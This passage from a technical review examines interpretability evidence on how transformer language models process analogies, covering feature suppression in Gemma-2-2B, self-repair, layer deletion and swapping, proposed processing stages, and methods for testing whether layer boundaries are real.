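| Layer 5, comparisons with public figures | no change | no change | no change |
| Layer 8, "analogies or comparisons" | no change | no change | fish |
| Layer 9, "comparison between two things" | no change | no change | sky |
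| Layer 13, "comparisons between disciplines" | no change | no change | no change |

Suppressing the "analogies" feature alone changed no answer. Two other features in the recognition band affected the bird prompt, but one of them only changed "air" to "sky", which the study lists as an expected answer. "Classroom" is also a reasonable place for a teacher. "Fish" is therefore the only clearly wrong answer from suppressing a single feature in the recognition band.

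Suppressing the layer 0 feature had the widest effect and made the model repeat the city. Alagbe and colleagues conclude that the template features are individually necessary, but of the four they tested individually, only this one affected the capitals.

They also tested a "backbone" for each prompt, made up of the features on the strongest paths through its attribution graph. These paths include five traced back from the answer and five traced forward from the input. Across the five prompts they ran 49 tests on single backbone features:

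| Layers | Tests | Tests that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–15 | 0 | – |
| 16–21 | 18 | 0 |
| 22–25 | 30 | 18 |

Almost all the individually necessary features are in the last four layers, outside every band. None of the labelled features from the three bands is on a backbone. In the capital prompts, all eight successful suppressions changed the answer to "the". Suppressing a feature so close to the output can change the final scores directly, and "the" is a common word after "to". The late features may help the model name any specific country, whether or not the prompt is an analogy.

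Edge weight in the graph was also a poor predictor of which features were necessary. In the Berlin graph, suppressing the feature with the largest edge weight (+198) made no difference, while the only necessary feature had an edge weight of −2.09. If that weight is the feature's effect on "Germany", removing the feature should have helped the answer slightly. The switch to "the" may therefore come from pushing the feature far below zero rather than from removing its normal effect.

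### Whole bands at once

The most striking results come from suppressing several labelled features together:

| Features suppressed together | Berlin | Rome | Tokyo | Teacher | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition band (4) | France | France | France | be | fish |
| Template band (5) | empty | empty | empty | to | to |
| Both bands (9) | : | : | : | : | : |
| Both bands and the layer 13 feature (10) | : | : | : | be | : |

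Alagbe and colleagues call the first row the most informative experiment in their paper. They argue that the model keeps the association between Paris and France but can no longer transfer the relation to Berlin. If so, the recognition features jointly carry out that transfer. In support of this, "France" is a coherent error, since it is a country. Suppression in layer 0 instead produced "Berlin", and suppression in the last layers produced "the", so the error depends on where the features are suppressed.

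Another possible explanation is that the model copies "France" from earlier in the prompt. There, "France" follows the words "is to", so ordinary induction heads would favour it when those words appear again. The disturbance might make the model copy "France" even if it still infers "capital of". But copying would also produce "hospital" for the teacher prompt and "water" for the bird prompt, and the model gave "be" and "fish". Copying fits only the three capital prompts, which all have the same source pair, so their "France" answers are closer to one observation than to three. Replacing Paris and France with Madrid and Spain would show whether the error changes with the source pair.

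General damage to the model could also produce these results. "Be", a colon and an empty answer seem more typical of a disrupted model than of one that has lost a single relation. When Alagbe and colleagues suppressed entire backbones, the model answered the capital prompts with "of of of of of", a repeated archaic spelling of "pleasure", and "country country". *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering sparse-autoencoder features at a constant strength often causes repeated words or wrong outputs in other tasks too.

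Suppressing several features together also disturbs the model more than suppressing one. Four vectors of length 20 at right angles to one another add up to a vector of length 40, and nine add up to one of length 60. If the vectors point in similar directions, as those for related features might, the sum of four has a length close to 80. A fair comparison would suppress four unrelated features from the same layers at the same strength.

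Alagbe and colleagues did not run this control. Their specificity tests each suppressed a single feature outside the backbone. Their table lists 12 such tests, 11 of which left the answer unchanged, although the text gives the result as 12 out of 13. Two of the features used as controls belong to the recognition band. Suppressing the layer 8 feature did not change the answer to the teacher prompt, and suppressing "analogies" did not change the answer to the bird prompt. Suppressing several features together can break every answer even when suppressing each one alone does not, so suppressing a set of control features together might also break the answers.

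The integration band was tested even less. Its layer 11 feature was never suppressed, and its layer 13 feature was suppressed only in a joint test, after the other two bands had already been suppressed. Suppressing it as well changed one answer, from a colon to "be". No experiment therefore tests what the integration band contributes by itself.

Alagbe and colleagues describe a causal hierarchy in which each band depends on the one before. Suppressing the template band causes a more severe failure, but this doesn't establish the hierarchy, because damage in layer 0 reaches every later layer. If the template features feed the recognition features, suppressing the template features should lower the activations of the recognition features. The study reports the model's output text but not these activations.

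### Boosting a feature

To test sufficiency, Alagbe and colleagues boosted a backbone feature at a strength of +20 on altered prompts and checked whether the original answer appeared. It did in 5 of 11 tests.

In all five successes, the boosted answer was already the correct completion of the altered prompt. For example, "Madrid is to Spain as Berlin is to" should produce "Germany" without any boost. The same was true of two of the failures, which used prompts such as "Nurse is to hospital as teacher is to". Only the remaining four prompts had a different correct completion and could therefore test whether the boost is sufficient, and it failed in all four.

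The Rome and Tokyo tests used the same feature, number 15360 in layer 20. Boosting it "induced" Italy on a prompt about Rome and Japan on a prompt about Tokyo, so the prompt must have determined which country appeared. The feature could still help the model name countries in general, but showing this would require comparing the probability of the answer with and without the boost.

### Confidence is not a measure of redundancy

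Alagbe and colleagues propose that well-learned answers have several parallel routes through the model, while uncertain ones depend on a fragile chain. They base this on the share of backbone features that changed the answer when suppressed singly, and include two additional analogies:

| Answer | Probability before suppression | Necessary backbone features |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 99.0% | 3 of 10 |
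| Italy | 97.4% | 4 of 10 |
| Germany | 97.3% | 1 of 9 |
| Kenya | 96.3% | 2 of 9 |
| cat | 75.6% | 0 of 4 |
| school | 48.6% | 3 of 10 |
| air | 11.7% | 8 of 10 |

The correlation between probability and the share of necessary features is −0.69 across the seven prompts, but 0.08 without the bird prompt. "Japan" and "school" have the same share of necessary features even though the model assigns "Japan" twice the probability.

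The bird result can also be explained without redundancy. "Germany" has a probability of 97.3%, which leaves at most 2.7% for any other token, so its logit is at least 3.6 higher than any other token's. "Air" may lead "sky" by only a fraction of that. A disturbance that reduces each lead by 1 could put "sky" ahead of "air" but would leave "Germany" in first place, even if the model had equally many routes to both answers.

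The same arithmetic could explain why suppressing four features changes the answer when suppressing one does not. If the effects add and each suppression reduces a lead of 3.6 by 1, suppressing any one feature leaves the answer unchanged, but suppressing all four reduces the lead to −0.4. Redundancy would make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, and checking for that requires scores, not just the top token.

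### Self-repair

A weak effect from suppression doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant either, because backup components may compensate. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's score with the fall in that score after they replaced the layer's output. The fall was often smaller than the contribution, although it should be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may need. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored most of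 the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next.

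Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the score is 15, a 2% increase restores 0.3 even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also warn that some apparent repair may be a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates.

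Whether the model reacts to the damage at all is still open. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the compensation is already present before any ablation. They had four models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for about half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons by degrees. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal and $\lambda = -1$ is the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

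$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ opposes the main signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. This looks like repair, although no new component has become active. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the weakening of heads that suppress the answer from the response of all other components. When ten retrieval heads were removed from the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression by the known suppressing heads therefore doesn't explain all of the repair, though some of the other components could also have been opposing the signal from the start.

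The scale used by Ahmad and colleagues also helps show how extreme the suppression in Gemma was. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 in an analogy and 0 in a matching sentence without one. Setting it to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -1$. Subtracting 20 from the original activation gives −10, or $\lambda = -3$, and subtracting 80 gives $\lambda = -15$. The response was linear only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1 and levelled off beyond that range, so an effect at −3 or −15 provides little evidence of what would happen if the feature were absent.

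A better way to look for backups is to compare a component's effect before and after removing another one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using GPT-2 small and prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three heads that normally supply "Mary" reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the two groups are redundant. With only the first three heads removed, holding the backups at their normal output lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the compensation did affect the answer.

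In Gemma, the corresponding test would measure the effect of suppressing the layer 8 feature with "analogies" intact and with "analogies" removed. If the layer 8 feature acts as a backup, suppressing it should have a larger effect when "analogies" is removed.

### Where an intervention works and where a function lies

A successful intervention is also weak evidence of location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, which restores activations in a corrupted run to find the layers that matter for a fact. The tracing results did not indicate which MLP layer to edit when replacing the fact with a new one, and edits could succeed well away from the traced location. In one of the other editing tasks, tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

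*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit shows where a model stores something. The Gemma study makes this inference about its bands. But subtracting a vector in layer 5 also changes the residual stream that layers 6 to 25 read, and any of those layers may malfunction as a result. The answer "France" could therefore result from a disturbance in layer 18, even though the suppressed features are in layers 5 to 9.

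To help separate these cases, an experimenter could subtract the vector in layer 5 and add it back after layer 9. If the answer were still "France", the damage must have happened between those two points. If it changed back to "Germany", the layers after 9 would be the ones that depend on the features.

### A better test

A stronger experiment would measure relation inference separately from answer retrieval. For inference, the prompts "Japan is to Tokyo as France is to" and "Japan is to yen as France is to" have the same query but different answers. The influence of the source pair is

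$$I = [\ell(\text{Paris}) - \ell(\text{euro})]_{\text{Tokyo}} - [\ell(\text{Paris}) - \ell(\text{euro})]_{\text{yen}}$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit and the subscript gives the second word of the source pair. If "Paris" leads by 5 after "Tokyo" and trails by 4 after "yen", $I$ is 9. If the source pair no longer matters, $I$ is 0.

For retrieval, the prompt would name the relation, as in "The capital of France is", and the score $R$ would be the lead of "Paris" over another capital. The experimenter would also track the score of "Tokyo" in the analogy to detect copying. The explanations for the "France" answers then predict different results:

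| Explanation | Inference score $I$ | Retrieval score $R$ | Score of "Tokyo" relative to "Paris" | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model loses the relation | Falls | Stays about the same | May rise | Do much less harm to $I$ |
| The model copies instead of applying the relation | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Rises | Cause less copying |
| Suppression does general damage | Falls | Falls | No consistent change | Do similar harm |

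The Gemma study most needs the matched-feature control. To show that their result depended on which heads they removed, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original set in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. For the recognition band, each random set should contain two features from layer 5, one from layer 8 and one from layer 9. These features should be about as active as the originals, and suppressing them should change the model's predictions on unrelated text by a similar amount. With 200 such sets, it would be easy to see whether suppressing the real band reduces $I$ by an unusual amount.

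McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B sometimes abandons an off-topic answer and starts again while steering is still active. Setting 26 features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, and they checked this result with random-feature controls and held-out prompts.

Suppression should increase in steps, for example by removing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of each feature's natural activation, without pushing it below zero. Recording both scores at every step, for each feature alone and for the whole set, would show whether the effects add up or whether some features compensate when others are suppressed.

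Features chosen on capitals and workplaces should then be tested on relations that weren't used to select them, such as currencies and opposites. The source pairs and wording should also vary, so that a feature for the phrase "is to" isn't mistaken for a feature for analogies. Each item should be one where the model knows both facts but needs the source pair to answer, as in the study by Lee and colleagues.

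An experimenter could look for a boundary by subtracting the recognition features' vectors and restoring them one layer later in each run, from layer 10 to layer 25. $I$ should stay high as long as the vectors are restored before the layers that use the features. A drop within one or two layers would show where the model uses them, while a slow decline from layer 10 to layer 20 would mean that it uses them throughout that range.

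## Whether transformer layers form stages on any task

A transformer always starts with token embeddings and ends with a next-token prediction, so some progression from words to meanings to predictions is likely on any text. If the bands of layers proposed for analogies only follow that progression, we learn little from them about how models process analogies in particular.

### Deleting and swapping layers

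In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how much individual layers and their order matter. They used four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32 layers. In one experiment, they deleted a single layer by setting its output to zero. In the other, they swapped two neighbouring layers so that, for example, layer 11 ran before layer 10. They then measured how well the models predicted ordinary text.

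After layers were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models. The middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping did less harm than deleting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a sharper contrast, in which only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other made almost no difference.

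If two neighbouring layers can be swapped with little damage, neither depends heavily on the other's output. Layers on either side of a sharp boundary between stages might be harder to swap, so the damage should peak there. Lad and colleagues found severe damage only near the ends of the models. But swapping neighbours doesn't test whether layers further apart must run in order. Layer 10 may have to run before layer 20 even if it can be swapped with layer 11.

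An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to a rare skill. If analogies made up 1% of the predictions, a layer swap that ruined all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Csordás and colleagues note that studies of layer skipping and swapping have consistently found models to be robust except in mathematics. Self-repair by later layers may also make a deleted layer look less important than it is.

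### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements from several model families and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join tokens into words and names | Early attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and the first layer is essential |
| Feature engineering | Build features that describe meaning | Probes read word meaning best in the middle layers, where the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
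| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that don't fit | Neurons that suppress tokens become most common in the last layers |

The evidence for the second stage includes a test of whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. In models with 28 to 48 layers, probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. However, the peaks were only a little above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the rise and fall are small.

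The last two stages overlap. Neurons that promote tokens are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them only near the end of the model. The layer where one count overtakes the other needn't mark a sudden change, as with the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium. Lad and colleagues call the four stages a hypothesis and warn that averaging over many tokens may hide effects specific to particular tokens.

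The model would go through these stages on the Paris example too, first processing "Berlin" as a word, then building features for the city and its country, and finally favouring "Germany". The bands in Gemma-2-2B partly resemble this sequence, since they begin with the template and move on to features about analogies.

### What the second half of the layers adds

Csordás and colleagues found a more abrupt change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it joins. The similarity is positive when the layer strengthens what is already in the stream and negative when it erases some of it. For much of the first half, layers mostly erased existing content, then switched to strengthening it around the middle.

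To see which layers build on one another, the researchers skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

$$\Delta_l = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the normal residual stream and $\bar{h}$ is the stream when a layer is skipped. If layer 60 contributes the same vector in both runs, its $\Delta$ is 0, so it doesn't depend on the skipped layer.

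Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. This could be partly because the residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a late layer usually contributes a smaller share of it. Yet skipping late layers affected the final prediction about as much as skipping early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work, but largely independently of one another. Evidence from the logit lens is consistent with this account, because its prediction also starts to approach the final one about halfway through the model.

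They then skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. If this holds for analogies, what Llama 3.1 70B computes about the source pair in the second half of its layers hardly matters for the answer. The finding is compatible with late retrieval heads, because the final position could still read from "France" in a late layer and mostly use information that earlier layers had placed there.

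The researchers recorded the largest change over all positions in their ten mathematics problems. Taking the maximum would reveal a dependence that appears only once, but one unusual token can also determine the result.

One might expect harder problems to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

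The score didn't rise with the number of steps in a question or with the difficulty of a mathematics problem, for which they used 20 examples per level. By contrast, Minegishi and colleagues found that the answer peaked in later layers for analogies with more entities. The two studies measured different things, and a delay in one step might barely change an average over all layers. The transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture doesn't require a fixed depth.

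*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It found that models underused their later layers across sizes, training methods and task demands. The study measured depth with cosine similarity and the logit lens, and it calls for better-validated measures.

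### A region with its own role in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a distinct range of layers. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes share a small workspace of information. Their main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose layer count is not public, so they give layer positions as percentages of its depth.

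They looked for concepts that the model was ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens skips the first multiplication.

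In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's lists contained little of interest. From about 38% of the depth, they contained concepts that persisted from token to token, and from about 92% they mostly contained the next token. For example, when Claude had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers, and finally the next piece of the sentence.

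Four statistics placed the boundaries at similar depths, but all four came from the same lens, so they aren't independent. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that early layers may contain verbal content that the lens can't detect. They also say that the change is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

One experiment tested the first boundary without the lens. The researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names and measured where the resulting activation lay between the activations for the two unblended names. In early layers, the activation followed the blend, so a 30% share of one country put it about 30% of the way towards that country. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a certain blend. This supports a change of behaviour at that depth. It doesn't by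 itself show that the boundary is narrow, because the sharp switch occurs as the blend changes, not from one layer to the next.

The researchers also tested what the model needs this content for. Removing the ten strongest lens directions across a range of layers had little effect on sentiment classification, finding the odd one out or MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The heaviest removal lowered performance well below that of the smaller, intact Claude Haiku 4.5 on analogy completion, translation, summarising and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that state what they are asking for. The removal therefore affects some tasks more than others, but the harm isn't limited to tasks that require inferring a relation. Because the heavier versions covered a different range of layers, the comparison doesn't test exactly where the region begins or ends.

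These general accounts place their boundaries at different depths:

| Study | Model | Layers | Main changes at relative depth | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Several families | 12–48 | About 0.5 and 0.85–0.9 | Logit lens and neurons that promote or suppress tokens |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | About 0.5, and the last few layers | Layer contributions and skipping |
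| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not public | About 0.38 and 0.92 | Jacobian lens and blended inputs |

The studies agree most that the final layers differ from the rest. A change in the middle layers that occurs on any task could explain several of the boundaries found for analogies. For example, adding concept vectors to Llama 3.1 70B worked best at a relative depth of 0.39, and Llama 3.1 8B recognised translation tasks at 0.41 to 0.50. To attribute such a boundary to analogies, a study needs to show that it doesn't appear on other prompts.

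### The dispute over BERT

Researchers had a similar argument about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 in versions with 12 and 24 layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for several kinds of linguistic information. Across the layers, these appeared in the order in which older software analysed text: parts of speech, sentence structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

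One of their measures, described on their conference poster, was a centre of gravity. The probe read a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned a weight $s_\ell$ for each. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

$$\bar{\ell} = \sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$$

If a probe put half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 10, the centre would be layer 6, even though layer 6 contributed nothing. The measure can rank tasks by depth, but it can't show that any task is concentrated in a few neighbouring layers.

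Tenney and colleagues also found that the order held on average but not for every decision. BERT could resolve an ambiguous word in a late layer, or revise an early decision using higher-level information. A hypothetical model might identify a word's part of speech at layer 2 in 80% of sentences and at layer 20 in the rest, and always resolve coreference at layer 6. The average layers would be 5.6 and 6, in the expected order, but in a fifth of the sentences the model would resolve coreference 14 layers before it identified the part of speech.

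Averaging can even create an order that no example follows. Suppose half the analogies are easy and half are hard. In the easy ones, the relation and the answer both become readable at layer 8. In the hard ones, both form at layer 16, but only the answer is readable. The relation's average is then layer 8, since only the easy analogies count towards it, while the answer's average is layer 12. The relation appears to come four layers earlier, although the two steps coincide in every analogy. The averages that Biran and colleagues reported for two-step questions could mislead in the same way, because decoding worked less often for the intermediate entity than for the answer. Comparing only the cases where both are readable would avoid this problem.

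In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work and an earlier study that had assigned surface, syntactic and semantic knowledge to successive layers. They concluded that the neat separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their own probe, GridLoc, also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds. Using it, they found stronger regularities than the division by layers, and they argue that depth may not be the best way to explain BERT.

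Their criticism concerns BERT, which reads context on both sides of a word, and they didn't find it to be unstructured. But the criticism also applies to analogies. If a probe pools "France", "Berlin" and the final "to", what looks like an order of layers may be a difference between positions. Retraining the probe with another random seed may also move its peak.

### Finding boundaries without reading labels

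A researcher can look for boundaries in the activations themselves, without deciding what any feature means. One common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers, with one row per input and each column centred on zero, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

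where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the layers arrange the inputs identically, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. Uniform growth in the residual stream therefore has no effect on it.

Lad and colleagues calculated CKA for every pair of layers and found blocks of similar layers in models including GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and Pythia 2.8B (32 layers). Gurnee and colleagues found three blocks in Claude, but they compared the directions their lens assigns to words rather than activations on particular prompts.

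A heat map of such similarities can appear to show blocks even when activations change steadily from layer to layer, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. Comparing pairs of layers that are equally far apart is safer. If activations change at a constant rate, layers 2 and 4 should be about as similar as layers 4 and 6, but if there is a boundary between layers 4 and 5, layers 4 and 6 should be clearly less similar.

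Intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways the activations vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its surface has only two dimensions. One estimator uses the distances from each of $n$ points to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

If the second neighbour is always 10% further away than the first, the estimated dimension is about 10.5, and if it is always 5% further away, the estimate is about 20.5. A peak at layer 12 would mean that the inputs differ in the most ways there. The peak might separate layers that build up distinctions from layers that discard them, but a broad peak gives no sharp boundary. The estimate also depends on the prompts, so 100 analogies about capitals may have a lower dimension than 100 varied sentences for reasons unrelated to the model's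 stages.

Gurnee and colleagues measured a different dimension, that of the lens directions for the whole vocabulary. It rose sharply at the start of the proposed workspace and again, less strongly, near the end.

### Telling a step from a slope

A change-point test asks whether a series of measurements shifts at a particular layer. These invented scores, for a model with ten layers, could come from a probe for the relation:

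| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Smooth rise | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Both series average 20 over layers 0 to 4 and 70 over layers 5 to 9. From these averages alone, a researcher could not tell the series apart and could describe either one as two bands.

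Fitting both a step and a straight line to each series distinguishes the two series. A step fits the first series exactly, while the best straight line leaves a total squared error of about 1,515. The line fits the second series exactly, while the best step leaves a total squared error of 2,000. Comparing a step only with a flat line would find a "boundary" in both series, so the comparison must include a gradual alternative.

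The averaging problem affects this test too. Suppose that the smooth series is an average over nine prompts, and that on each prompt the score jumps from 0 to 90 in a single layer. The jump happens at layer 1 for one prompt, at layer 2 for another, and so on up to layer 9:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that switches at layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
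| Prompt that switches at layer 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average of all nine prompts | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

At layer 3, three of the nine prompts have switched, so the average is 30. The average rises smoothly across layers even though each prompt switches in a single step. A gradual average can therefore come from sharp changes within prompts, but it rules out one sharp boundary at the same layer for every prompt, which a fixed band implies.

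To find out which applies, an experimenter can measure each prompt separately, for example by calculating the share of the total rise that occurs in the largest single jump. This share is 100% for each of the nine prompts and 11% for their average. Lining up the prompts at their switch layers before averaging would also restore the step. But if the scores are noisy, lining them up at their largest jumps will produce a step from random variation alone. To avoid this, the experimenter can find the switch with one wording of an analogy and measure the jump with another.

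A more informative approach is to estimate the width of the change, using a curve that can be steep or gradual:

$$s(\ell) = a + \frac{b - a}{1 + e^{-(\ell - c)/w}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the scores before and after the change, $c$ is its midpoint and $w$ sets its width. The score goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over about $4.4w$ layers, which is 2.2 layers when $w$ is 0.5 and 8.8 when $w$ is 2. Refitting the curve to many random resamples of the prompts would show how certain $c$ and $w$ are. Treating the ten layers as independent observations would overstate the certainty, since each layer inherits most of its residual stream from the one before.

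### The control with a stated relation

None of these measures can show whether a boundary is specific to analogy. Testing that requires running the same analysis on matched prompts that state the relation. "France is to Paris as Germany is to" and "The capital of Germany is" have the same query and answer, but only the first requires the model to infer the relation. A boundary that appears at the same layer in both kinds of prompt probably reflects factual recall or the general effect of depth.

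These two prompts also differ in length and wording, and only the analogy mentions France. A second control could keep the analogy and vary only the heading before it, comparing "Capital cities: France is to Paris as Germany is to" with the same analogy after a neutral heading of the same token length, such as "Next question:". Gurnee and colleagues used a similar design, placing the same passage after different questions so that they could attribute any difference within the passage to the question. Both controls are useful, because even with the heading, a model may still infer the relation from France and Paris, whereas the short prompt contains no source pair.

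The comparison should use the same countries, positions and fitting method in every condition. For example, a probe in a 26-layer model might distinguish "capital" from "currency" at the final position from layer 14 in analogies, but from layer 9 when the prompt states the relation. If "Berlin" starts to lead the other candidates at layer 20 in both conditions, the five-layer delay plausibly comes from inferring the relation, and the boundary at layer 20 belongs to recall. If the relation instead becomes readable at layer 9 in both, the probe detects no separate band of layers for inferring it in analogies.
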